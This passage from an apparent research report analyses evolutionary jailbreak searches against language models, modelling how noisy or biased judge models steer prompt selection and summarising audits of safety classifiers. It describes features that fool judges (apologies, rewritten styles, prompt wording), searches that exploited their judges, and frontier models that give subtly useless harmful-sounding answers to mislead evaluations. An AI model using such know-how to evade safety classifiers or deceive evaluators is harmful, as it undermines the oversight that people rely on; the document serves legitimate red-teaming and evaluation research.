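The same reasoning gives the selection gradient for a whole population. A candidate enters two tournaments on average and wins each with probability ½ + (*q* − *q̄*)/2, where *q̄* is the population average. It therefore expects 1 + *J*(*p* − *p̄*) offspring, and the slope of this line is *J*. Since the selection term in the Price equation is a slope multiplied by a variance,

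expected gain in average *p* per generation = *J* · Var(*p*)

This is the gain before rewriting changes the offspring. Variance can't be negative, so selection never lowers the expected average as long as *J* is positive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the same argument to derive Fisher's fundamental theorem, by which average fitness, without mutation, keeps rising until all surviving types are equally fit.

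Judge errors reduce the first factor, *J*, and similarity between candidates reduces the second, and either can ruin a run. An *s* of 0.014, which left the worse variant a 40% chance of winning from an even start in a population of 30, can come from a very poor judge (*J* = 0.14) and two prompts that differ by 0.1, or from a good judge (*J* = 0.8) and prompts that differ by less than 0.02. Replacing the judge would help a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

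Chance in which candidates reproduce can hide the expected gain in a single generation. Suppose 30 candidates have an average *p* of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge has *J* = 0.8. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 per generation, while chance moves the average by about 0.02 in either direction. Over several generations, the gains add up in proportion to time, while the random changes grow only with its square root. If rewriting keeps restoring the variation, the accumulated gain equals the typical random change after about six generations (calculations done for this report).

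Other selection rules change the slope. In tournaments of three, the gradient is *J*(2 − *q̄*), which is nearly 2*J* when few candidates succeed and close to *J* when most do. If the program breeds only from candidates with a yes verdict, the gradient is *J*/*q̄*. Both results, derived here, assume a large population. Both rules also speed up drift.

### Target luck, judge luck and the choice of test requests

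A candidate's score can be wrong by chance for several reasons, each with a different remedy. The target may happen to give an unusual response. The judge may give a different verdict if it scores the same response again. If the program tests the candidate on a set of harmful requests, the candidate may happen to work better on those requests than on others.

Judging the same response again reduces only the judge's randomness, so reducing the randomness from the target requires a new response. The table below gives the typical error when the program estimates *p* by averaging the verdicts, subtracting *b* and dividing by *J* (calculated for this report). It assumes a prompt with *p* = 0.4 and a judge with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 whose errors are independent on every verdict.

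| Scoring method | Standard deviation of the estimate of *p* |
|---|---|
| One response, one verdict | 0.62 |
| One response, ten verdicts | 0.50 |
| One response, unlimited verdicts | 0.49 |
| Two responses, one verdict each | 0.44 |
| Ten responses, one verdict each | 0.20 |

Judging two fresh responses works better than judging one response any number of times. The table also overstates the benefit of repeated judging, because a judge that misreads a response once is likely to misread it the same way again.

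AutoRISE repeats judging by taking a majority vote of three judge models. If each judge had these error rates and the three erred independently, the vote would have a *J* of 0.94, and the better prompt's chance of winning would rise from 54% to 54.7%. AutoRISE also scores a whole batch of attempts in each cycle, so it doesn't depend on single responses. When Gautam and colleagues replayed their final sets of 200 prompts against frontier models, the overall ASR varied by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points between runs, although individual prompts often failed to work again. Random variation in single responses mostly averages out over 200 prompts. But the replays used the same prompts each time, so this spread doesn't include variation from which prompts or requests are in the set.

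That luck can be considerable. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an ASR of 50% measured on 150 requests has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and they list published evaluations that used as few as 40. With 40 requests, the standard deviation is about 8 points. Only testing on more requests can reduce this part of the error, because new responses to the same requests leave the choice of requests unchanged. Testing all candidates on the same requests cancels some of the luck, since an easy request is easy for all of them, but candidates that happen to suit those requests keep their advantage.

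Some programs remove randomness from the target's responses by setting its temperature to zero, so that a prompt either always works or never does. This maximizes Var(*p*) for a given average, which helps selection. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how success changes with temperature on 100 harmful requests. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' success probabilities spread over many more values. The drawback of zero temperature is that the program selects for success under a setting most users never see. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can look robust at this setting and still give harmful answers fairly often under normal sampling.

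### Graded scores and heritability

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Miller and Goldberg worked out how noise affects tournaments in this case. If both the true scores and the noise are bell-shaped, and the noise is equally large for every candidate, then

gain per generation = *I* · *σ*²(true) / √(*σ*²(true) + *σ*²(noise))

Here *σ*²(true) is the variance of the candidates' true scores and *σ*²(noise) is the variance of the noise. *I* is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the parents' average score exceeds the population's. It is about 0.56 for tournaments of two and 0.85 for tournaments of three.

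Animal and plant breeders use an equivalent formula, the *breeder's equation* *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and *R* is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on. *forqs* (2013), a paper on a program that simulates genomes, checked the equation in simulations with heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the populations responded as it predicts.

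In a red-teaming run with a noisy judge, the selection differential *S* is the selection intensity *I* times the standard deviation of the observed scores. Only a share *h*² = *σ*²(true)/(*σ*²(true) + *σ*²(noise)) of *S* is real, because high scores are partly luck. Multiplying *S* by *h*² gives Miller and Goldberg's formula, assuming that offspring are exact copies of their parents.

Noise weakens selection fairly gently in this formula. The gain falls by 29% if the noise has the same standard deviation as the true scores, and by 68% if it has three times that standard deviation. *Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation* gives a matching rule for time, in which the number of generations a run needs grows in proportion to √(1 + *σ*²(noise)/*σ*²(true)). A run whose noise has three times the standard deviation of the true scores therefore needs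 about three times as many generations as a run without noise.

A single yes-or-no verdict is much noisier than that. For the 30 candidates above, *J*²Var(*p*) is 0.0064 and the total variance of a verdict is *q̄*(1 − *q̄*), or about 0.24, so the verdict's heritability is less than 3%. If selection used the exact value of every *p*, two-way tournaments would raise the average *p* by about 0.056 per generation. With one verdict per candidate, the gain would be about 0.008, or 0.010 if the judge were perfect. These gains are calculated here, assuming that *p* is roughly bell-shaped.

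Stronger selection makes up for some of this, but only up to a point. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) reports simulations of 100,000 individuals with bell-shaped variation and noise. Even in a population that large, stronger selection sped up adaptation only up to an optimal strength at each noise level, and slowed it beyond that.

The assumption of equal noise also matters. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, studied a dice game in which a player adds up rolls and can stop at any time, but loses everything on rolling a four. They evolved populations of 100 players who stopped at 10, 16 or 22. When the program bred from the top half, the cautious players took over. When it bred from the top tenth, the players who held out for 22 took over, although they lost everything more often. Reproduction in proportion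 to score strongly favoured 16, the stopping point with the best average. Two-way tournaments also favoured 16, but much less steadily, and Goschin and colleagues prove that tournaments can cycle when score distributions differ in shape.

With graded scores, a red-teaming program could make the same kind of choice without anyone intending it. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and one prompt averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05 while another averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first outscores the second 69% of the time. But if a prompt must score above 0.75 to become a parent, the second is about 80 times as likely to become one. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem because a candidate's *q* alone determines how much its verdicts vary.

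There is some evidence that judges' noise is unequal. *Evolution without an Oracle*, from November 2025, tested how consistently its judge scored charts. In one test, the judge scored each chart five times with the image slightly rescaled or blurred by noise. Charts with higher average scores had less variable scores, with a correlation of −0.57 (*p* = 0.028). In the other test, the judge scored each unaltered chart ten times at a high temperature. The correlation was −0.44 but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098).

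These figures work out to only about 15 charts per test (calculated here), so the pattern is tentative. Part of it may also come from the scale, since a score near the top has little room to rise. If red-teaming judges behave the same way, weak candidates get lucky scores more often than strong ones do, and a strict cut-off makes this worse.

### The case that noisy judges still steer the search

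Noise of this kind may not matter much in the end. The expected gain is positive whenever *J* is above zero, so a bad judge should only slow the search. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Rate or Fate?* about models trained by reinforcement learning on rewards from an imperfect checker. They show that their training method follows the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which types with above-average fitness grow more common. If *J* is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks to zero, and noise affects only how fast this happens. The share stays the same if *J* is zero, and grows until bad answers take over if *J* is negative.

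They tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs and corrupting its rewards to set *J* at different values. As the theory predicts, accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) also cites a finding by Plesner and colleagues that random errors in up to 15% of rewards do little harm to this kind of training. Flipping 15% of verdicts at random gives a *J* of 0.7, so a tournament would keep 70% of its gain.

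Evolution with a language-model judge also seems to work in practice. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, populations of only four solutions improved over three rounds. On a set of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% for the best initial solution to 61.9%. On hard instruction-following tasks, 95% of answers met every constraint, compared with 72% for a single attempt by the underlying model.

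Beyer and colleagues think that noise is slowing down safety research, but they also present two counterarguments. Image generation advanced quickly even though its standard metrics were biased and often disagreed with human perception, and a small, noisy test can be enough if the improvement is large. The second point also applies to selection between prompts. If one prompt works 80% of the time and another 10%, and a judge with *J* = 0.8 scores each once, the better prompt has a 78% chance of winning.

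These results make a good case that a noisy judge can guide a search, which is probably right for large populations and large differences. However, the "rate, not fate" result describes averages and, like Rattray and Shapiro's result for infinite populations, leaves out drift. In Rad and colleagues' equations, nothing changes when *J* = 0, but a finite population with *J* = 0 drifts until one line takes over. When *J* is small and positive, drift can still determine the outcome before selection does, so slower selection does change where a small population ends up.

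The practical results are also hard to attribute to selection alone. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, the judge's written feedback explains some of the improvement. On two of the paper's four benchmarks, the judge that guided the search also gave the final scores. The software projects met more requirements after evolution, but the share that met all of them fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, probably a difference of only one or two projects.

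### What consistency can show

Developers often defend a judge by showing that it is consistent. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than the judge's randomness. This is the same ratio as *h*² when the judge's randomness is the only noise counted. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, the correlation for a single score was 0.933 with altered images and 0.895 at high temperature. By Miller and Goldberg's formula, a heritability of 0.895 reduces the gain by only about 5%.

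But the correlation depends on how much the items differ in quality. If the standard deviation of the charts' true quality were a quarter as large and the judge's noise stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.895 to about 0.35 (calculated here). A population descended from one or two successful prompts may well be that uniform. The judge also scored the same charts repeatedly, so the test does not measure luck in producing them.

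Agreement between different judges is a somewhat stricter test, and the results vary a lot with the material. In *VIAS* (2026), two judges checked whether a model's answers complied with an organisation's values and agreed on 87.6% of 41,376 verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.544. The judges would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance (calculated here from those two figures), because most answers fell under the same label.

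Agreement was lower in *RISE* (2026), which describes a system that evolves attacks on image generators and is separate from AutoRISE. On 582 images from the system's own attacks, other judges agreed with the judge that guided the search on 75% to 84% of verdicts. This range excludes judges that refused to score many of the images or were far too strict. Agreement may have been lower because of the medium, the choice of judges, or because a search's own outputs are harder to judge.

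Selection depends on how candidates rank against each other, so agreement between judges on rankings matters too. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored 160 test conversations for harmful compliance. Rankings from one pair of judges had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlations for the other two pairs were only 0.65 and 0.60. A program could choose quite different parents from the same candidates depending on its judge.

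Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Two judges that call every response harmless always agree, and both have a *J* of zero. Matching text against a list of refusal phrases gives the same result every time, whether or not that result is correct. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the difference between reliability, which concerns random variation, and validity, which concerns whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Miller and Goldberg's formula can't separate the two because it counts any repeatable part of a score as true variance, including repeated mistakes.

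Different judges can also make the same mistake. AutoRISE uses three judges from different companies (OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek) partly to make this less likely. Even so, Gautam and colleagues found that the majority vote differed from human labels on about 10% of the responses in three public test sets. Some of those labels may be wrong, but wherever the vote was wrong, at least two judges had given the same wrong verdict.

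## Repeatable judge errors and selection for the wrong trait

A mistake that several judges share probably has a common cause. For instance, a judge might treat a solemn tone as a sign of harm, whatever the response contains. If a prompt reliably elicits that tone from the target, the judge overrates it every time, along with any offspring that inherit whatever produces the tone. This is *repeatable judge error*, and selection favors the prompts that benefit from it just as it favors prompts that really succeed.

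### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a population has 40 prompts, each with a true success probability *p* of 0.2. Five contain a phrase that makes the target answer in a solemn tone but doesn't change how harmful the answer is.

The first judge errs at random on 10% of responses, harmful or not. The second judge errs only by counting every solemn response as a success. Harmless solemn responses make up 5/40 × 0.8 = 10% of the total, so this judge is also wrong 10% of the time. A developer who checked both judges on the first generation would find them equally accurate.

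With the first judge, every prompt has a judged success probability *q* of 0.26, so the phrase is neutral and spreads to the whole population by drift in one run out of eight. With the second judge, prompts with the phrase have *q* = 1 and the others have *q* = 0.2. In two-way tournaments, this gives the phrase a selection coefficient of 0.8, ten times the coefficient for a prompt with *p* = 0.4 over one with *p* = 0.3 under a fairly good judge. The table shows the expected course of the run with the second judge, ignoring chance and assuming that offspring copy their parents (calculated here).

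| Generation | Prompts with the phrase | Attempts judged successful | Attempts truly successful | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 35% | 48% | 20% | 72% |
| 4 | 73% | 78% | 20% | 42% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 20% | 23% |

The judge does not change during the run, but its accuracy drops sharply because selection fills the population with cases it gets wrong. Accuracy measured before the run is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at the end.

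The phrase also keeps selection from improving true success. A rewritten prompt with *p* = 0.4 and no phrase loses most of its contests against prompts with *q* = 1. If the better prompt has the phrase, its *q* is also 1, so it has no advantage over the others, and true success drifts once the phrase has taken over.

Scoring the winning prompts again on fresh responses exposes the first judge's errors. Prompts it had just scored as successful succeed only 26% of the time on the second try. The second judge gives its top-scoring prompts a perfect score again, and would do so in every repeat of the run. A developer needs human labels or a judge without the same weakness to find its mistake.

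Smaller biases work the same way. Let *e* be the amount by which a prompt's inherited features shift its judged success probability, so that *q* = *b* + *Jp* + *e*. With two-way tournaments and one verdict per candidate, the expected gain in average *p* per generation is then

*J* · Var(*p*) + Cov(*e*, *p*)

If *e* and *p* are unrelated, the bias doesn't change how much true success rises in the first generation, but it makes the judged score overstate the gain. With *J* = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both *p* and *e*, the rise in true success accounts for 39% of the rise in the judged score (derived here). In a small population one line eventually takes over, and the line with the highest *e* may not have a high *p*.

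Repeatable judge errors select for the wrong trait only if prompts inherit whatever triggers the error. A judge may misread a response every time because of an odd detail in it, but the next response to the same prompt is unlikely to contain that detail, so the error acts as random noise in the population.

### Features that sway judges

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two responses was safer. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that differed only in a superficial feature, so the right answer was always a tie. Most judges rated a copy as safer if it opened with an apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copies' wins minus their losses equaled 97% of all pairs. Cohere's Command R strongly preferred the versions without an apology. In more realistic comparisons between different models' responses,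 an apology changed win rates by up to 15 percentage points, and the order of the two responses changed them by up to 29.

A response's style can also change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in three styles, and human annotators confirmed that the harmful ones were still harmful. One style raised the share of harmful responses that HarmBench's classifier missed from 12% to 36%. Two of the other three judges also missed more, by 10 and 20 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more, but it flagged somewhat more harmless responses.

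These features mostly make judges miss harm. In a red-teaming run, a prompt that draws harmful answers in a style the judge tends to miss would get low scores and die out. The developer would find no such prompts in the final population and might conclude that the target doesn't have that weakness, which is arguably worse than a few false alarms.

Targets can also cause the opposite mistake. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) reports that some frontier models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong or useless in practice. If "harmful" means useful to an attacker, a prompt that reliably triggers this behaviour could have a high *q* and a *p* near zero.

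Most of the error in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges was repeatable. Running a judge a second time at temperature zero changed between 0% and 5.7% of its votes, but the judges disagreed with the human majority on 29% to 38% of pairs. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the humans had more detailed guidance than the judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports the same pattern in essay marking. Its judges were very consistent, but each was wrong in its own direction, so repeating a judge's ratings makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

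Random error can still be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly graded answers to 29 questions, and 44.7% of the variance in their scores was noise between repeats. A developer can average out this noise by collecting more scores, but that does not remove a bias.

### A human audit of judges under attack

Developers usually validate judges on a fixed set of labelled responses. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested them on responses that attacks produce. They picked 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The simplest attack repeats the request and samples several answers. Another tries up to 10,000 random variants and uses a judge to pick out a success. Two use gradients to search for text to add, and one of these also optimises a judge's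 score directly. The fifth uses a second language model to revise the prompt repeatedly.

A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those above 0.5, using a five-point scale on which partial compliance or more counted as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, as long as the target was trying to comply.

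In this sample, people labelled 5,205 of the 6,642 successes that StrongREJECT had reported as harmless (78%) and the other 1,437 as harmful (22%). The paper swaps these two percentages, but its counts show which is which. It also gives the total number of labels as 6,442 in one place. The 6,642 it gives elsewhere is correct, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and paid annotators labelled 4,272.

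Schwinn and colleagues next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every combination of attack and target, so random guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy varied a lot between targets. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

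Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For attacks on the Llama model, JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the attack.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that neither human-rated harm nor the judges' scores clearly rose as the attacks went on. The search may have been selecting for judge errors, but the StrongREJECT filter could also explain the result. An attack that turns refusals into answers produces more flagged responses, and each one may be no more harmful than before, as the researchers suggest in an appendix. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence that the attacks made no real progress.

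Judge errors have a clearer effect on reported success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of requests for which a judge flags at least one response. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In their main example, the attack with thousands of random variants had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. With that many attempts, the judge is likely to flag at least one harmless response, even if such errors are rare.

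They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the judge's errors are independent, five flagged responses will include at least one real success 71% of the time (calculated here). But if one feature of the prompt causes the judge to wrongly flag all five, the extra responses don't help find a real success.

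The researchers also raised average judge accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests where it was highest. Some of this gain is probably luck, because they seem to have chosen the requests and measured the improvement on the same labels. If the accuracies come from the balanced subset, each request has about 27 responses on average. Even if all 100 requests were equally difficult, keeping the best 41 would then raise the apparent accuracy by roughly 4 to 9 points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap (calculated here).

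### From accuracy to discrimination

On balanced data, accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate *a* and the true-negative rate 1 − *b*. Judge discrimination is therefore

*J* = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 57% gives *J* = 0.14, which is low enough for the worse of two similar prompts to win often in a small population. An accuracy of 53% gives 0.06, and the 70% accuracy on the easier requests gives 0.40. The HarmBench classifier's 45% accuracy gives −0.10, so selection would favour the worse prompts.

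These values don't apply to a whole run, though, because the filter removed nearly all the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose a judge catches 60% of harmful responses and flags 46% of the harmless ones in the filtered data, giving *J* = 0.14. If nine in ten of a run's harmless responses are plain refusals that the judge always clears, its false-positive rate over the run is only 4.6%, and *J* is about 0.55 (calculated here). The filter also removed any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. If other judges miss those too, the true *J* is lower.

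The lower figure may still matter late in a run. At first, selection mostly separates prompts that get refusals from prompts that get answers, which judges do well. Once nearly all the survivors get answers, the judge has to compare responses much like those in the filtered data, and *J* falls towards 0.14.

### Audits of other and newer judges

All four judges in that audit date from 2024, and other audits give much better results. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on the 596 responses that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judging methods, five of which ran on the same recent Qwen model. One of Mu's two datasets has 330 responses, none of them explicit refusals, so the high scores there do not come from easy cases. The evaluator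 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) judged attacks on models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. It flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. The table gives values of *J* calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Responses | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges from 2024, average | Filtered and balanced, Schwinn and colleagues | 0.06 or 0.14 |
| HarmBench classifier | Its validation set, Gao | 0.81 |
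| Three small general models with grading instructions | The same set | 0.05 to 0.52 |
| HarmBench classifier | 100 responses in their original style, Eiras and colleagues | 0.66 |
| WildGuard | The same 100 responses | 0.86 |
| JailbreakBench's grading prompt | 330 non-refusals, Mu | 0.64 |
| JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions | The same 330 responses | 0.88 |
| The leaderboard's own evaluator | Attacks on 2026 models, *AI Security Leaderboard* | 0.74 |

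The HarmBench classifier has a *J* of 0.81 on its own validation set, 0.66 on another set, and close to zero on some of Schwinn and colleagues' responses. *J* therefore depends on both the judge and the responses, and a value measured on a benchmark may not hold for the responses a search finds.

Newer judges are probably better, but the evidence is mixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) predicted in advance that WildGuard would agree with people at least 90% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.8. On 1,200 responses from 15 models, the weighted results were 88% and 0.517. Most of the errors on adversarial prompts were false positives. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, gave attack success rates about 30% apart on the same targets.

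Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two human raters labelled 240 responses, many of them chosen because automatic judges disagreed, and classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases. For the ambiguous cases, it is hard to say what the true success probability is.

An overall *J* can also hide a repeatable error that varies by topic. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber security. Suppose a biology prompt and a cyber prompt both have *p* = 0.4. If we ignore false positives, which were below 3% in both areas, their judged success probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.35. The cyber prompt then has a selection coefficient of nearly 0.09, even though both prompts are equally effective (calculated here). In a single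 mixed population, the search would move away from biology. An archive with separate cells for each topic would keep this error from affecting the competition for cells.

### Panels of judges

A common remedy is a majority vote of several judges, which Gautam and colleagues use in AutoRISE. A phrase that fools one judge doesn't change the verdict unless it also fools another, so a panel should make the search harder to mislead.

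How much a majority vote helps depends on how many errors the judges share. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three judges share half of their errors, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and shared errors account for about 87% of the majority's errors. Voting therefore removes most of the random error that slows selection, but leaves the repeatable error that can steer it toward the wrong trait.

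Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine language models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effectively independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but a developer needs human labels to identify that judge.

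Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. At 0.39, a panel of three judges provides about as much information as 1.7 independent votes. Kohli's tasks did not involve safety, so the exact figures may not apply to red-teaming.

Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem in safety judges. The average of several judges' scores had no clear relationship with human ratings, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong about a response. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have dropped in these cases.

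Judges that share instructions can make the same errors even when the models differ. AutoRISE's panel first used grading instructions from StrongREJECT, and all three judges tended to count a response as harmful if it merely engaged with the topic. On 100 labelled responses from JailbreakBench, the panel caught 98% of the harmful ones, but only 46% of the responses it flagged were harmful. After Gautam and colleagues rewrote the instructions, precision rose to 82.5% and the panel still caught 94.5% of the harmful responses. Rewriting the instructions helped far more than adding judges could have. By the calculation used for the table above, it raised *J* from about 0.32 to 0.83 with the same judge models.

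Panels can still be worthwhile if developers choose the members with their weaknesses in mind. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges, two of which had opposite biases about the order of responses. It resisted superficial features better than their panels of all the large models or all the small ones, but apologies and response order still affected it.

### Searches that exploited their judges

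This happened in an early version of Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan describes in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. This version kept prompts according to the probability a classifier assigned to the response being unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target. The classifier flagged safe responses, so the archive filled with ineffective prompts. Samvelyan's team then switched to a judge that compares two responses, which proved harder to fool.

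When Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the two designs against each other, the version that selected on Llama Guard's score did worse with GPT-4 as the judge. They attributed this to overfitting to Llama Guard. That seems likely, but the version with the comparison judge could also have done better partly because that judge, also a prompted language model, classifies harm similarly to GPT-4.

Yuan and colleagues concluded from their human study that AgenticRed's evolved systems had found high-quality attacks and had not merely exploited the judge. This is good evidence that selection on an imperfect judge can produce real attacks, but the systems may still have exploited the judge to some extent, since it counted a quarter of the harmless responses as successes.

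A check with other automatic judges is less convincing. *REPRO* (2026) describes an evolutionary prompt optimiser with a reported ASR of 100%. Its developers rescored the successful attacks using two benchmarks' published grading instructions and found no false positives. They acknowledge that this check can't put an upper limit on false positives when the judge being checked also guided the search.

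Some of these errors are avoidable because the judge doesn't need to see everything that offspring inherit. Dharna and colleagues also describe ACES, a system that fills an archive with programming puzzles. A language model wrote comments claiming that its puzzles required certain skills, and these comments misled the model that labelled the puzzles. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. AutoRISE's judges see the attack prompt as well as the target's response, so the prompt's wording can influence the verdict even if it has no effect on the target. Hiding the prompt would prevent this, though a judge may then need the original harmful request to understand the response.

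## Ceiling and floor effects: when candidates stop differing

A run can drift even if its judge never makes a mistake. With two-way tournaments and one verdict per candidate, the expected gain per generation is *J* · Var(*p*). If every candidate has the same true success probability *p*, that gain is zero however good the judge is. Selection also fails if the candidates differ but their scores don't reflect the difference.

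Differences between candidates can disappear for four reasons. The target may be so lenient that nearly every prompt works, or so strict that almost none do. The score scale may be too coarse, or the program may give a candidate full marks if any one of many attempts succeeds. With a very lenient or very strict target, the candidates really are alike, so a better judge can't help much. With a coarse scale or an any-success score, the responses usually still contain the differences, but the scoring discards them.

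### Lenient and strict targets

If the candidates' success probabilities *p* have an average of *p̄*, their variance can't exceed *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). It reaches that limit only when every candidate either always succeeds or always fails. The limit is 0.25 at an average of 0.5, but only 0.0099 at an average of 0.01 or 0.99. When the average is this close to 0 or 1, two-way tournaments can raise it by at most about one percentage point per generation, and usually by far less.

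Suppose 30 candidates face a strict target and their values of *p* lie between 0 and 0.02. Even with a perfect judge, the best candidate has a selection coefficient of only 0.02 over the worst. Multiplying by the population size of 30 gives 0.6, below the threshold of about 1 under which drift starts to dominate.

A ceiling effect on a lenient target does less damage than a floor effect. If nearly any prompt works, the developer learns that the target has little protection, though they could have learned this without an evolutionary search. The main risk is that someone reads meaning into features the survivors share by chance. With a floor effect, a run with no successes could mean either that the target is safe or that the search never had any differences between candidates to select on.

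At the floor, a search's success depends heavily on its starting material. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* describes a program that assembles prompts from a pool of building blocks and promotes blocks that repeatedly score well. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, it promoted 40 blocks from a curated pool and none from a random pool of the same size. A floor effect would produce this result, since the program can't promote anything if nothing scores. But the random pool may also have contained useful blocks that came up too rarely to score repeatedly.

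### Coarse score scales

A yes-or-no verdict puts every candidate into one of two groups, and the program has to choose at random within a group. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured how often such ties occur when a judge picks training data for language models. Three judges scored 15,406 candidate answers in several formats. With yes-or-no verdicts, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of prompts. A scale from 0 to 100 separated candidates better, but it was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

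But finer scores didn't clearly lead to better results. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on data from the experiment, and training on the judges' choices beat training on random ones, but no format was detectably better than another. Ties may matter less in fine-tuning because it averages over thousands of choices, while selection in a population of 30 involves much less averaging.

Ties can also make a judge less useful than its overall accuracy suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge helped choose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. The judge tied 67% of pairs and achieved 21% of the improvement possible with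 perfect choices. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21% to 61%.

If 67% of the mixed contests in a two-way tournament ended in a tie, the selection coefficient could be at most 0.33, even if the judge got every other contest right (calculated here), though that would still be strong selection. Ties become a serious problem when they affect nearly every contest, or when the judge also makes many mistakes in the rest.

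Some judges give most of their scores within a narrow part of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four judges scored solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores widely, while two Qwen models scored most solutions near 10. A developer who saw only the Qwen scores might think the solutions were all excellent.

At the floor, a scale can hide progress by giving different failures the same score. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems in which a filter blocks some requests before they reach the model. If blocked requests and model refusals get the same score, an attack that passes the filter but is refused scores no higher than one that is blocked. Liu and colleagues propose an intermediate score for attacks that get past the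 filter.

Their method is reinforcement learning, which trains one attacker model instead of breeding a population. The method compares 12 attacks on the same goal and skips the group if the standard deviation of their rewards is below 0.001. An evolutionary program that must fill its next generation can't skip a tied group, so its choice of parents is random.

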